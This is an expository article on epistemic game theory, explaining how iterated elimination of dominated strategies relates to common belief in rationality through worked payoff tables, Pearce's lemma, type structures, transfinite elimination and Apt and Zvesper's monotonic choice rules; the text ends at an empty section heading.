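# Common belief in rationality, iterated elimination of strategies, and learning agents that model each other

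## Games, beliefs about others, and choice rules

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Bonanno (2015), in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, writes that these participants, or players, were traditionally taken to be intelligent, rational individuals, but can also be non-thinking organisms in evolutionary biology, artificial agents in computer science and ordinary people in behavioural work.

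Theorists predict play in two main ways. In iterated elimination, they cross out the bad strategies, see which of the remaining ones have now become bad, and repeat until there are no more to cross out. In the other approach, they assume that each player follows some rule for choosing, believes that the others follow theirs, believes that the others believe this, and so on, and then work out which strategies are still possible. The field that develops this second approach, epistemic game theory, took shape in the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Bonanno strictly separates the algorithm from the hypothesis about states of mind. The separation is justified because people often present an elimination procedure as a picture of how players think, and whether players who think that way would choose the surviving strategies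 has to be proved.

### Strategies, beliefs and dominance

A strategic game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy profile is a combination of one strategy per player, and each payoff function assigns a number, called a utility, to every profile. Players choose without seeing each other's choices.

A pure strategy is one of the listed options, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them. The usual example used to motivate mixed strategies is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Theorists disagree about whether players really randomise. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) assume that players always choose pure strategies and interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other players'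 uncertainty about which pure strategy that player will choose.

A belief, in the simplest case, is a probability distribution over what the others will do. The expected utility of a strategy s under a belief p is its average payoff across everything the others might do, weighted by the probabilities in p. A strategy is a best response to p if no other strategy has a higher expected utility under p. In most of this literature, a player is rational if their chosen strategy is a best response to their own belief. This definition doesn't restrict the belief, which may be unreasonable. Perea's *From Decision Theory to Game Theory* (2025) accordingly begins by treating a game as a collection of one-person decision problems.

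Strict and weak dominance compare strategies without using beliefs about what others will do. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. It is weakly dominated if some other strategy never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Dekel and Siniscalchi summarize the textbook interpretation as "rationality plus correct beliefs", and correct beliefs are a strong requirement. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) gives a coordination game in which both players get 2 if they both choose option 1, 1 if they both choose option 2, and nothing if they differ. The game has three equilibria, in which both choose 1, both choose 2, or both choose 1 with probability one third.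 Suppose one player chooses 1, expecting 1, while the other chooses 2, expecting 2. Both are rational, and each can believe that the other is rational by assuming that the other also expects their choices to match. But they get nothing, and their choices are not an equilibrium. Eliminating dominated strategies does not rule out this outcome, because neither option is dominated.

### Three rounds of elimination

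In other games, elimination leaves a single strategy profile. In the game below, Row chooses T, M or B and Column chooses L, C or R. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 |

M pays Row 1 whatever the other player does. An even mix of T and B pays 1.5 against L, 1.5 against C and 2 against R, so it strictly dominates M, and M is eliminated. Neither T nor B dominates M alone, because T pays 0 against C and B pays 0 against L.

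This argument works even if Row cannot randomize between T and B. Whatever Row believes about Column, the expected payoffs of T and B average at least 1.5, so at least one of them is 1.5 or more. M's expected payoff is only 1, so M is not a best response to any belief.

At first, Column has no strategy to eliminate. L is best against T, R is best against M, and C is best if Column gives T a probability of 0.6 and M a probability of 0.4, since C is then worth 1.4 and L and R are worth 1.2 each. Once M is eliminated, L strictly dominates both C and R: against T and B respectively, L gives Column 2 and 1, C gives 1 and 0, and R gives 0 and 0. (C also weakly dominates R at this stage.) With only L left for Column, T gives Row 3 and B gives 0, so B is eliminated too. Only (T, L) remains, which is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

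Each of these rounds corresponds to an assumption about the players' rationality and beliefs. The first requires only that Row is rational, since a rational Row never plays M. The second requires that Column is rational and believes that Row is rational. Column then gives M no probability, so L is the only best response. Column's rationality alone would not be enough, because a rational Column who gave M enough probability could play R. The third requires that Row is rational, believes that Column is rational, and believes that Column believes Row is rational. Row then expects L and plays T. Without that last belief, Row could rationally play B, because Row could expect C from a Column who thinks M quite likely.

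Other games take more rounds and need longer chains of belief. Theorists cover all of them by assuming that the chain has no end.

### Mutual belief, common belief and common knowledge

In this literature, believing an event usually means assigning it probability 1. There is mutual belief in an event E if every player believes E, and this is written B(E). B(B(E)) is then the event that every player believes that every player believes E. There is common belief in E if B(E), B(B(E)), B(B(B(E))) and all further levels hold.

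Bonanno gives an example showing that mutual belief in rationality does not rule out every strategy that iterated elimination removes. Each player has four strategies, chooses rationally, and believes that the other does too. Player 2 chooses g because Player 2 expects Player 1 to choose D. But D is rational only if Player 1 thinks Player 2 might choose h, which is strictly dominated. So Player 2 believes that Player 1 is rational, but also that Player 1 does not believe Player 2 is rational. Rationality is therefore not common belief, and Player 2 chooses g even though iterated elimination removes it in the third round.

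Common knowledge has the same layered structure as common belief, with "knows" in place of "believes". The idea goes back to David Lewis's book *Convention*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Stephen Schiffer, Robert Aumann and Gilbert Harman with independent definitions in the 1970s. Knowledge cannot be wrong, so if E is common knowledge, E is true. Under common belief, everyone may be mistaken about E or about each other. In the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), Bonanno calls common belief the more appealing notion but teaches with common knowledge because it is simpler to explain.

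Assuming common knowledge of rationality instead of common belief in it often makes no difference to the prediction. Bonanno shows that the two assumptions allow exactly the same strategy profiles when being rational means never choosing a strategy that another beats in every case the player considers possible. Common belief is the weaker assumption, since it doesn't require anyone to be infallible about anyone else's mind. However, players can share a common belief in rationality and still fail to be rational, so the standard hypothesis is "rationality and common belief in rationality". Dekel and Siniscalchi point out that the separate assumption of rationality is redundant in models where players also hold correct beliefs about their own strategies and beliefs.

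### Types: a finite code for an infinite hierarchy

Row's first-order belief is a probability distribution over Column's strategies. Row's second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each consisting of a strategy and a first-order belief of Column's. Row's third-order belief also covers Column's second-order beliefs, and so on. This infinite sequence is called a belief hierarchy.

Dekel and Siniscalchi show why the pairs are necessary. Suppose two players try to match, each choosing H or T. Player 1 thinks that Player 2 is equally likely to choose H or T, and also equally likely to expect H or T from Player 1. These beliefs don't determine whether Player 1 believes that Player 2 is rational, because Player 1 might think that Player 2 chooses H when expecting H, or when expecting T. Only a joint distribution over choices and expectations distinguishes the two cases.

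John Harsanyi found a compact way to write all this down in 1967–68. In a type structure each player has a set of types, and each type comes with a single probability distribution over the other players' strategies *and types*. Those types have distributions of their own, so following the references from one type to the next recovers the full hierarchy. Here is a small type structure for the three-by-three game, with two types for each player:

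| Type | Belief about the other's strategy and type | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Row's r1 | certain of L, played by c1 | T |
| Row's r2 | certain of C, played by c2 | B |
| Column's c1 | certain of T, played by r1 | L |
| Column's c2 | 0.6 on T, played by r1; 0.4 on M, played by r1 | C |

At the first order, r2 expects Column to play C. At the second, r2 thinks Column plays C while assigning probability 0.6 to T and 0.4 to M. At the third, r2 thinks Column assigns that 0.4 to a Row who plays M while expecting L, which would be a mistake, since T gives Row a payoff of 3 against L.

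Removing strategy-type pairs level by level shows which types hold common belief in rationality. Rationality alone leaves T for r1, B for r2, L for c1 and C for c2. Next, c2 drops out because it gives positive probability to an irrational Row. Then r2 drops out because it is certain of facing c2. Only r1 playing T and c1 playing L remain. B disappears at the third step, as it did in the elimination of strategies.

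A type specifies what a player believes but not what the player does, so c2 can imagine r1 playing M. For the same reason, common belief in rationality can be false. Suppose Row is r1 and plays T, while Column is c1 but plays R by mistake. Both types hold common belief in rationality, yet Column is not rational. Common knowledge of rationality would rule this out.

Dekel and Siniscalchi insist that types are only a device for describing belief hierarchies, which are the real objects. This warning applies especially to small type structures, which leave out beliefs that players might well have. For instance, no type in the table has R as a best response, although a Column player who expected M would choose it.

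### Choice rules in general

So far "rational" has meant maximising expected utility, but neither approach requires this. A choice rule specifies which strategies a player may choose, given what the player thinks the others might do. Expected-utility maximisation is one such rule. It permits every strategy that is a best response to some belief over the set of strategies the others might play.

Apt and Zvesper (2010), in *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games*, define a choice rule as a property relating a strategy, the player's available alternatives and a set of opponents' strategies. Examples are being a best response to some belief, not being strictly dominated and not being weakly dominated. Different players may use different rules. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, starts from an arbitrary relation between strategies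 and beliefs, with "is a best response to" as the main application. Galeazzi and Marti (2023) go further in *Choice Structures in Games*. They describe players by choice functions, without assuming any further properties, and build hierarchies of these functions instead of probabilities.

A different choice rule can change the prediction. Halpern and Pass, in *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008), study players who minimise regret. A strategy's regret against an opponent's choice is how far its payoff falls short of the best payoff available against that choice. The player picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the three-by-three game, Row's largest regret is 3 with T (if Column plays C), 3 with B (if Column plays L) and 2 with M. A regret-minimising Row, restricted to pure strategies, therefore chooses M, which an expected-utility maximiser discards first. Column's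 largest regrets are 3 for L, 1 for C and 2 for R, so Column chooses C. Elimination by this rule ends after one round, at (M, C) instead of (T, L).

Both approaches apply to any choice rule. We can repeatedly eliminate the strategies the rule rejects, applying it each time to those that remain, or we can suppose that every player follows the rule and that this is common belief. When do the two approaches give the same answer, and which general properties of a choice rule guarantee that they do? Do agents that learn from payoffs or by predicting one another make the choices that either approach prescribes?

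### Two meanings of "convergence"

These questions are easy to confuse because people use the word "converge" when discussing all of them. Two *definitions* converge when they pick out the same strategies, which is a mathematical fact about a game and a choice rule and doesn't involve time. When Zoble writes that elimination continues "until the process converges", the rounds are still steps in an argument about a game that the players may play only once. *Play* converges when agents who meet repeatedly settle into a stable pattern, which is a fact about how they learn.

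Neither kind of convergence implies the other. Two people who play the coordination game every day may well settle on option 1, although elimination rules out none of the four outcomes. Conversely, elimination and common belief in expected-utility maximisation both single out (T, L) in the three-by-three game, but two learners could still end up elsewhere if their learning method is bad enough. Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that equilibrium cannot arise from strategic reasoning alone, and suggest that learning theory may offer a more compelling justification for Nash equilibrium.

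## Why common belief in expected-utility maximisation gives iterated elimination

In the three-by-three game, each round of elimination needed one more level of belief in the players' rationality. The same correspondence holds in every finite game. For any strategy in such a game, these three conditions are equivalent:

- The strategy survives iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.
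- The strategy is rationalizable, meaning that it survives iterated elimination of strategies that are a best response to no belief about the others' surviving strategies.
- A player who is rational and holds common belief in rationality could choose the strategy.

Adam Brandenburger calls this the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently introduced rationalizability and asked what follows from the players' rationality and information alone. According to Brandenburger and Dekel's *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987), Tan and Werlang in 1984 and Bernheim in 1985 formally proved that rationalizability is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality. Zoble traces the theorem to Brandenburger and Dekel's paper and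 to Tan and Werlang's *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* (1988), but adds that the early literature doesn't seem to contain it in its modern form.

### Pearce's lemma

The first two conditions use different tests for a bad strategy, but Pearce proved that the tests agree. A strategy is not a best response to any belief if and only if some other strategy, pure or mixed, strictly dominates it.

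One direction is easy because the argument that ruled out M works in general. If a mixture strictly dominates s, then under any belief at least one of the pure strategies in the mixture has a higher expected payoff than s.

The other direction is more surprising. If s₀ is a best response to no belief, then for every belief there is something better than s₀, but it might be a different strategy each time. The lemma guarantees a single mixture that is better than s₀ against everything. Pearce found it by inventing a second game, and Zoble gives a version of the argument. The player faces an imaginary adversary, and the player's payoff is the improvement over s₀:

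v(s, t) = u(s, t) − u(s₀, t)

Here u is the player's payoff in the original game and t is the opponent's strategy, which the adversary now picks. The adversary receives −v(s, t), so the game is zero-sum. Like every finite game, it has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, (σ, τ). Then for every t,

v(σ, t) ≥ v(σ, τ) > v(s₀, τ) = 0.

The first inequality holds because τ is the adversary's best response to σ, so no t makes the improvement smaller. The second holds because σ is a best response to τ and s₀ is not, since s₀ is never a best response. The last term is zero because it is the improvement of s₀ over itself. So σ has a higher expected payoff than s₀ against every t, which means that σ strictly dominates s₀.

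If s₀ is M in the three-by-three game, the improvement from playing T instead is 2 against L, −1 against C and 1 against R. The improvement from playing B is −1 against L, 2 against C and 1 against R. In the equilibrium of the second game, the player mixes T and B evenly, the adversary mixes L and C evenly, and the expected improvement is 0.5. The even mixture of T and B is the same one that eliminated M before.

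The lemma applies in every round, with the opponents' surviving strategies in place of the full set. In a finite game, it makes no difference whether we compare a strategy with all of the player's original strategies or only with those that remain. For any belief about the opponents' surviving strategies, some original strategy is a best response. That belief was also possible in every earlier round, so this best response was never eliminated and is still among the remaining strategies.

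### From common belief to survival, and back

We call a collection of strategies self-justifying if each strategy in it is a best response to some belief that gives probability 1 to the other players' strategies in the collection. Brandenburger and Dekel call this a best reply set, and Zoble says it has the best response property.

Under rationality and common belief in rationality, each strategy a player can choose is a best response to a belief that gives probability 1 to the strategies the other player can choose under the same assumptions. Suppose Row chooses s under these assumptions. Row is certain that Column is rational, that Column believes Row is rational, and so on. Since there are countably many of these events and Row gives each probability 1, Row also gives probability 1 to all of them holding together. Row is therefore certain that Column's strategy is one Column can choose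 under rationality and common belief in rationality. Because Row is rational, s is a best response to this belief.

Elimination never removes a member of a self-justifying collection. If the whole collection remains after n rounds, each member is still a best response to a belief about the remaining strategies, so it survives round n + 1. Players with common belief in rationality therefore choose only surviving strategies.

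For the converse, we construct a type that justifies each surviving strategy. Elimination stops because the game is finite. At that point, every surviving strategy s is a best response to some belief p(s) about the other player's surviving strategies. We choose one such belief for each s and define a corresponding type t(s). This type assigns the probability that p(s) gives to the opponent's strategy s′ to the opponent choosing s′ *and being of type t(s′)*.

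Strategy s is a best response for t(s), so a player of that type who chooses s is rational. A player of type t(s) is also certain that the opponent's strategy is a best response for the opponent's type, and hence that the opponent is rational. Since this holds for every type in the structure, the player is certain that the opponent is certain of the player's rationality, and so on at every higher level.

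Bernheim gives a simple example of this construction, a game in which players A and B have four strategies each. A's best response to b₃ is a₁, and to b₁ it is a₃. B's best response to a₃ is b₃, and to a₁ it is b₁. So A can play a₁ because A expects b₃, from a B who expects a₃, from an A who expects b₁, from a B who expects a₁, and the cycle repeats. Four types, each certain of facing the next, are enough to represent this infinite chain of beliefs. A's strategy a₄ is a best response only if A gives b₄ positive probability, but b₄ is not a best response to any belief, so neither strategy is rationalizable.

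Brandenburger and Dekel show that the same construction also describes a kind of equilibrium. A mediator privately recommends a surviving strategy to each player. A player who receives the recommendation s forms the belief p(s), and following s is optimal under that belief. This requires much less than Nash equilibrium, because the players may disagree about how the mediator picks recommendations. Brandenburger and Dekel prove that the strategies that can be played in these "a posteriori equilibria" are exactly the rationalizable ones.

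### Point, independent and correlated beliefs

The theorem depends on which beliefs players may hold. In *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, Apt and Zvesper (2018) distinguish three kinds. A point belief is certainty about what every opponent will do. An independent belief assigns each opponent a separate mixed strategy. A correlated belief is any probability distribution over the opponents' combined choices.

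In the three-by-three game, C is a best response to a suitable mix of T and M, but not to any point belief, because L or R is always better against a single strategy. If players could hold only point beliefs, C would be eliminated in the first round along with M, but the final answer would still be (T, L).

In other games, allowing only point beliefs changes which strategies survive. Suppose Column gets 1 for matching Row's coin and 0 otherwise, while Row gets 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. Column also has a safe option that gives Column 0.6 and Row 0 whatever Row does. If Column is certain of Row's choice, matching it gives 1, so the safe option is never a best response to a point belief. But if Column thinks heads and tails are equally likely, matching gives only 0.5 on average and the safe option is best. No mixture of heads and tails dominates the safe option, because every mixture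 gives 0.5 or less against at least one of Row's choices. The safe option therefore survives elimination of strictly dominated strategies, even though players who hold only point beliefs would never choose it. This is why Pearce's lemma needs beliefs that can spread probability over several strategies.

With two players, independent and correlated beliefs are the same thing, because there is only one opponent. With three they can differ dramatically. In an example of Brandenburger and Dekel's, player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A, B or C. Player 3's payoffs are:

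| | U, L | U, R | D, L | D, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If player 3 thinks that (U, L) and (D, R) each have probability one half, B gives an expected payoff of 0.7 and A and C give 0.5 each, so B is best. But if player 3 treats the other two players' choices as independent, the probability of (U, L) or (D, R) is a weighted average of the probabilities of U and D, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. B then gives at most 0.7 times the expected payoff of the better of A and C, so it is never a best response under independent beliefs.

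Whether B is eliminated determines which other strategies survive. When player 3 chooses A or C, player 1 gets 1 from U and 0 from D, and player 2 gets 1 from L and 0 from R. When player 3 chooses B, players 1 and 2 get 2 each from (U, L) or (D, R) and 0 otherwise. Under independent beliefs, B is eliminated first, then D and R, then C, leaving only (U, L, A). Under correlated beliefs, B is not eliminated, D and R are reasonable choices for players who expect B, and all seven strategies survive.

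Pearce's lemma extends to three or more players only if players' beliefs can treat their opponents' choices as correlated. The adversary in the proof chooses for all the opponents together, so the mixed strategy τ may correlate their choices. In the example, B is not a best response to any belief that treats the opponents' choices as independent, yet nothing strictly dominates it. Bernheim and Pearce originally required beliefs to be independent in this sense, and Bernheim warns that his procedure is not equivalent to iterated deletion of dominated strategies.

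Theorists disagree about whether to require independent beliefs or allow correlated ones. Brandenburger and Dekel think independence suits a setting like a laboratory, where the players sit in separate rooms and the game includes any device that could coordinate them. Outside the laboratory, two players may have seen the same news or grown up with the same customs, so a third party can reasonably expect their choices to be correlated even if they have not colluded and neither influences the other.

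### What Nash equilibrium needs in addition

The theorem requires each player's beliefs to make sense of the others' choices, but the beliefs need not be correct. In Bernheim's cycle, exactly one player has guessed wrong in each of the four combinations of a₁ or a₃ with b₁ or b₃. If they play a₁ and b₃, for example, A correctly expected b₃ but B wrongly expected a₃. The game's only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂), which pays each player 3. Bernheim points out that two players who are equally good at outguessing each other would average 3.5 each by sticking to the four combinations, so they might both prefer to avoid their equilibrium strategies.

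Bernheim argues that expecting an equilibrium is a matter of psychology, not rationality. He borrows Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists go to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, the native has no obvious place to go.

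*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions for Nash equilibrium. In the paper, a player knows something if they give it probability 1, and a player's conjecture is their belief about the others' choices. Aumann and Brandenburger first observe that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the others.

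Players' choices can be in equilibrium even without mutual belief in rationality. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example, two players of the earlier coordination game both choose option 2, the less rewarding one, and each is certain that the other will. These choices are in equilibrium. But the first player thinks there is an even chance that the second is of a type who expects the first to choose either option with equal probability, and who irrationally chooses 2 anyway.

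Usually players don't know each other's choices, so the main results concern conjectures. For two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if the payoff functions, the players' rationality and the conjectures are all mutually known, meaning that both players know them. Suppose Colin thinks that Rowena might choose a. He knows that she is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture, so a must be a best response to her conjecture. The same argument applies to whatever Rowena thinks Colin might choose. Tan and Werlang had assumed common knowledge, and Aumann and Brandenburger showed that mutual knowledge is enough. The players' actual choices need not be best responses to each other. In matching pennies, for example, both players may expect an even chance of heads and tails, but whatever they choose, one of them would have done better by switching.

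With three or more players, equilibrium requires stronger conditions. Payoffs and rationality must still be mutually known, but the conjectures must be *commonly* known, and the players must have a common prior, which means their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Aumann and Brandenburger show why with a third player, Matt, who watches Rowena and Colin play matching pennies. Matt can take a sure 2 or bet that the coins match, which pays 3 if they do and 0 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. If Matt instead thinks that each coin is equally likely to show either face but that they match with probability three quarters, the bet is worth 2.25 and he takes it. Everyone's rationality and conjectures can then be common knowledge, and any two players can agree about the third,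 but their conjectures are not an equilibrium.

A common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures rule this out. Since Rowena's conjecture is commonly known, it is the same whichever coin face she chooses. Under the shared prior, her choice is therefore statistically independent of everyone else's, and so is Colin's. Matt can no longer expect their coins to match more often than they would by chance. Aumann and Brandenburger also show that, even with a common prior, no finite number of levels of knowledge of the conjectures is enough to replace common knowledge.

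These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Knowledge of what other people expect is probably the hardest condition to satisfy. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows which statistics about customers the salesman has read, and so knows how he expects her to bargain. They admit that the story "has its pros and cons".

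### Elimination past the finite rounds

Many games have infinitely many strategies, such as all possible prices or bids. The theorem still holds if the strategy sets are compact (as closed and bounded intervals are) and the payoffs are continuous. Elimination may then take infinitely many rounds, but nothing more can be eliminated after rounds 1, 2, 3, and so on. Zoble argues that a strategy that survives every round has a justifying belief for each round. By compactness, some subsequence of these beliefs converges to a limit. The limit belief gives probability 1 to strategies that survive every round, and by continuity the strategy is still a best response to it.

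Without compactness, elimination can continue after infinitely many rounds. Barton Lipman first noticed this in 1994, and Apt and Zvesper describe his result as a two-player game in which a round after all the finite ones removes at least one more strategy. The following game, adapted from an example of Zoble's, shows how this happens.

Each player either stays out or names a number, which can be plain (0, 1, 2, …) or starred (0\*, 1\*, 2\*, …). Every starred number counts as higher than every plain one. If both players name numbers, the player with the higher number gets 1 and the other gets 0, and a tie gives both 0. If both stay out, they get 2 each, but if only one does, both get 0.

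Naming 0 never gives a positive payoff, and whatever a player believes, some other strategy has a positive expected payoff. So the first round eliminates 0. Then 1 can no longer beat anything, so the second round eliminates it, and so on through the plain numbers. The strategy 0\* survives all these rounds, because after n rounds it is still a best response to an opponent who names n. But once every plain number has been eliminated, 0\* has nothing left to beat. The next round eliminates 0\*, the one after eliminates 1\*, and so on until only staying out remains.

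Mathematicians number such rounds with ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers, and call the process transfinite. The later rounds need no levels of belief beyond the finite ones. For each n, a player can justify 0\* consistently with n levels of belief in rationality by expecting the opponent to name a large enough plain number. But no single belief works for all n, because every plain number is ruled out at some level. Common belief requires one type to satisfy all the levels at once, so it excludes 0\* even though no finite number of levels does. It then excludes 1\*, which a player could justify only by expecting the opponent to name 0\* or a plain number.

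Arieli (2010), in *Rationalizability in continuous games*, proved that when payoffs are bounded and continuous and the strategy sets are Polish spaces, elimination ends at or before the first uncountable ordinal, and that some games take that long. A Polish space, such as the real line or the whole numbers, has a complete notion of distance and a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The equivalence between rationalizability and common belief in rationality holds for all games with such payoffs and strategy sets.

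### Choosing a belief for every survivor at once

The finite proof also chose a justifying belief p(s) for each survivor s. This step works when there are finitely many survivors, but it can fail when there is a continuum of them, even though each survivor has a justifying belief.

Zoble illustrates the difference with a game of challenge and defence. A defender has to justify a strategy s by naming a belief to which s is a best response. A challenger then picks an opponent's strategy that this belief allows, the defender has to justify that one, and so on. The defender loses if they cannot justify a strategy. A strategy is rationalizable exactly when the defender can always answer the next challenge. But a type requires more than an answer to each challenge, because it has to contain probabilities for what the opponent expects. The answers to all possible challenges must therefore fit together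 into something that can be assigned probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that each player chooses a number from 0 to 1, and that A is some set of these numbers. Suppose also that the payoffs make a number in A a best response only to certainty that the opponent chooses 1, and a number outside A a best response only to the belief that the opponent's choice is uniformly distributed. All the numbers are rationalizable. A player who chooses a number outside A must believe that the opponent's choice is uniformly distributed, and also believes that the opponent is rational. For this player, the probability that the opponent is certain of 1 must equal the probability that the opponent's number is in A, which is the total length of A. But the usual axioms of set theory imply that some sets have no well-defined length. If A is one of them, this probability is undefined, and no type can justify the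 player's choice.

Zoble constructs such a game by adding strategies that are never best responses but rule out all the unwanted beliefs. So in ordinary mathematics the theorem is false for arbitrary payoffs. To prove it for a particular class of games, we need a measurable selection, which is a way of choosing p(s) for all survivors s (or for all but a set of probability zero) so that questions like the one above always have answers.

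For well-behaved games, standard theorems provide one. Zoble shows that these include games with bounded payoffs of Baire class one, played on locally compact Polish spaces, in which every point has a compact neighbourhood. A function is of Baire class one if it is the pointwise limit of a sequence of continuous functions, so it may have jumps. For example, a bidder's payoff in a sealed-bid auction jumps when their bid overtakes the highest rival bid. If ties are split evenly, this payoff is a limit of payoffs that change steeply but continuously.

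Zoble proves that in these games the set of pairs (s, p) in which s is a best response to p is a Borel set, meaning it can be built from open sets by countably many simple operations. The set of rationalizable strategies is then regular enough to allow a measurable selection at every level of belief. This argument doesn't extend to all discontinuous payoffs, because the set of pairs need not be Borel when payoffs are of Baire class two, the next level of complexity. To cover every bounded Borel-measurable payoff function, Zoble has to add an axiom that one player always has a winning strategy in certain infinite two-player games.

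A second counterexample shows that a rationalizable strategy can be incompatible with rationality and common belief in rationality even when the set of pairs itself is measurable. It assumes the Continuum Hypothesis, according to which no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. The strategy 0 is a best response only to the uniform belief on the interval from 0 to 1, and every other number x in the interval is a best response only to certainty that the opponent chooses a particular number φ(x). To justify 0, a type would need a probability distribution over pairs (x, φ(x)) in which x is uniform. Zoble uses the hypothesis to define φ one value at a time, making it so erratic that no such distribution exists. So no type can justify 0, even though 0 is rationalizable.

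Zoble shows that if the theorem held for every game with bounded payoffs on Polish spaces, every set of real numbers would have a well-defined length, which contradicts the full axiom of choice. In set theory with only a weaker form of choice, the general theorem is equiconsistent with the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, meaning that one can be assumed without contradiction if and only if the other can. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite number too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations, and the usual axioms, if consistent, can't prove that one exists. The general theorem therefore requires a stronger assumption than ordinary mathematics does.

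These difficulties come from the use of probabilities, and a weaker notion of rationality avoids them. It requires only that players avoid strategies that are strictly dominated given what they think the others could do, so they need no probabilities. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (2025) describes a 2007 proof by Chen and colleagues that, in any game, common knowledge of this kind of rationality allows exactly the profiles that survive the corresponding elimination procedure, however many rounds it takes.

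## Which choice rules make the two approaches agree

The proof that common belief in expected-utility maximisation leads to iterated elimination uses little about expected utility beyond a property called monotonicity. This property means that a best response to some belief about a set of opponents' strategies remains one when the set grows, because the player can still hold the same belief. Many other choice rules are also monotonic. Apt and Zvesper showed that monotonicity alone guarantees that players who follow a rule, and hold common belief that everyone does, choose only strategies that survive elimination by that rule.

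### Monotonic choice rules

Apt and Zvesper write a choice rule as a property φ(s, A, B). It holds if strategy s is acceptable to a player who can choose from the set A and thinks the others might choose anything in the set B. Let H be the set of all the player's strategies in the original game. The rule is monotonic if

φ(s, H, B) and B ⊆ B′ together imply φ(s, H, B′).

In other words, an acceptable strategy never becomes unacceptable because the player considers more possibilities about the opponents.

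The rule "choose a best response to some belief about B" is monotonic, whether players hold point, independent or correlated beliefs, because a larger B allows more beliefs. The same is true of any rule that accepts a strategy if *some* belief about B supports it. The rule "avoid strictly dominated strategies" is also monotonic, because a strategy that strictly dominates s must do better than s against everything in B, and that only gets harder as B grows. A rule that takes all of B into account at once may not be monotonic. For example, "avoid weakly dominated strategies" can accept a strategy that ties with another when B contains only L, but reject it when B also contains R and the strategy does worse than the other against R.

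Elimination starts with all the strategies in the game. In each round, an operator T keeps a player's strategy s if φ(s, H, B) holds, where B is the set of the opponents' remaining strategies, and removes s otherwise. The process may take transfinitely many rounds, but it always ends because T never adds a strategy. Different players may use different rules, as long as each rule is monotonic.

### Why common belief leads to survival

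Apt and Zvesper represent beliefs without probabilities. Each state in a model specifies every player's strategy and which states each player considers possible. A player believes an event if it occurs in every state the player considers possible. A player follows their choice rule in a state if their strategy is acceptable under that rule against the set of strategies the others choose in the states the player considers possible.

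Four states are enough to describe Bernheim's cycle, in which A's best responses are a₁ to b₃ and a₃ to b₁, and B's are b₁ to a₁ and b₃ to a₃:

| Actual state | State A considers possible | State B considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, b₁ | a₁, b₃ | a₁, b₁ |
| a₁, b₃ | a₁, b₃ | a₃, b₃ |
| a₃, b₁ | a₃, b₁ | a₁, b₁ |
| a₃, b₃ | a₃, b₁ | a₃, b₃ |

In every state, both players choose a best response to what they expect. Rationality is therefore common belief in all four states.

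The proof, slightly simplified, starts with the set E of all states in which everyone follows their rule and this is common belief. G is the collection of strategies that players choose in at least one state in E. In the example, E contains all four states, and G consists of a₁ and a₃ for A and b₁ and b₃ for B.

In a state in E, each player believes that everyone follows their rule, that everyone believes this, and so on. So the player considers only states in E possible. The player's strategy is acceptable against what the others choose in those states, and all of these choices are in G. By monotonicity, the strategy is also acceptable against the whole set of the others' strategies in G. For example, A chooses a₁ because A expects b₃, but a₁ is also acceptable against the set {b₁, b₃}, because A could still expect b₃.

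Applying T to G therefore removes nothing, so G ⊆ T(G). This makes G a post-fixpoint of T, which generalises the self-justifying collections in the expected-utility proof.

The last step uses a theorem by Alfred Tarski. The theorem requires T to be monotonic, meaning that X ⊆ Y implies T(X) ⊆ T(Y), and this holds if every player's rule is monotonic. It also requires a complete lattice, which is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Collections of strategies form one because we can always take their unions and intersections. The theorem then implies that applying T repeatedly, starting from the full game, ends at the largest collection that T leaves unchanged, and that this collection contains every post-fixpoint.

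Elimination never removes anything in G, for the same reason as in the expected-utility proof. If G lies inside the collection X that remains after some round, then G ⊆ T(G) ⊆ T(X), so G also lies inside the collection that remains after the next round. It therefore lies inside what remains after any infinite series of rounds too. This argument works for strategy sets of any size and any number of rounds, and it also applies to common knowledge.

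### Why survivors are always possible choices

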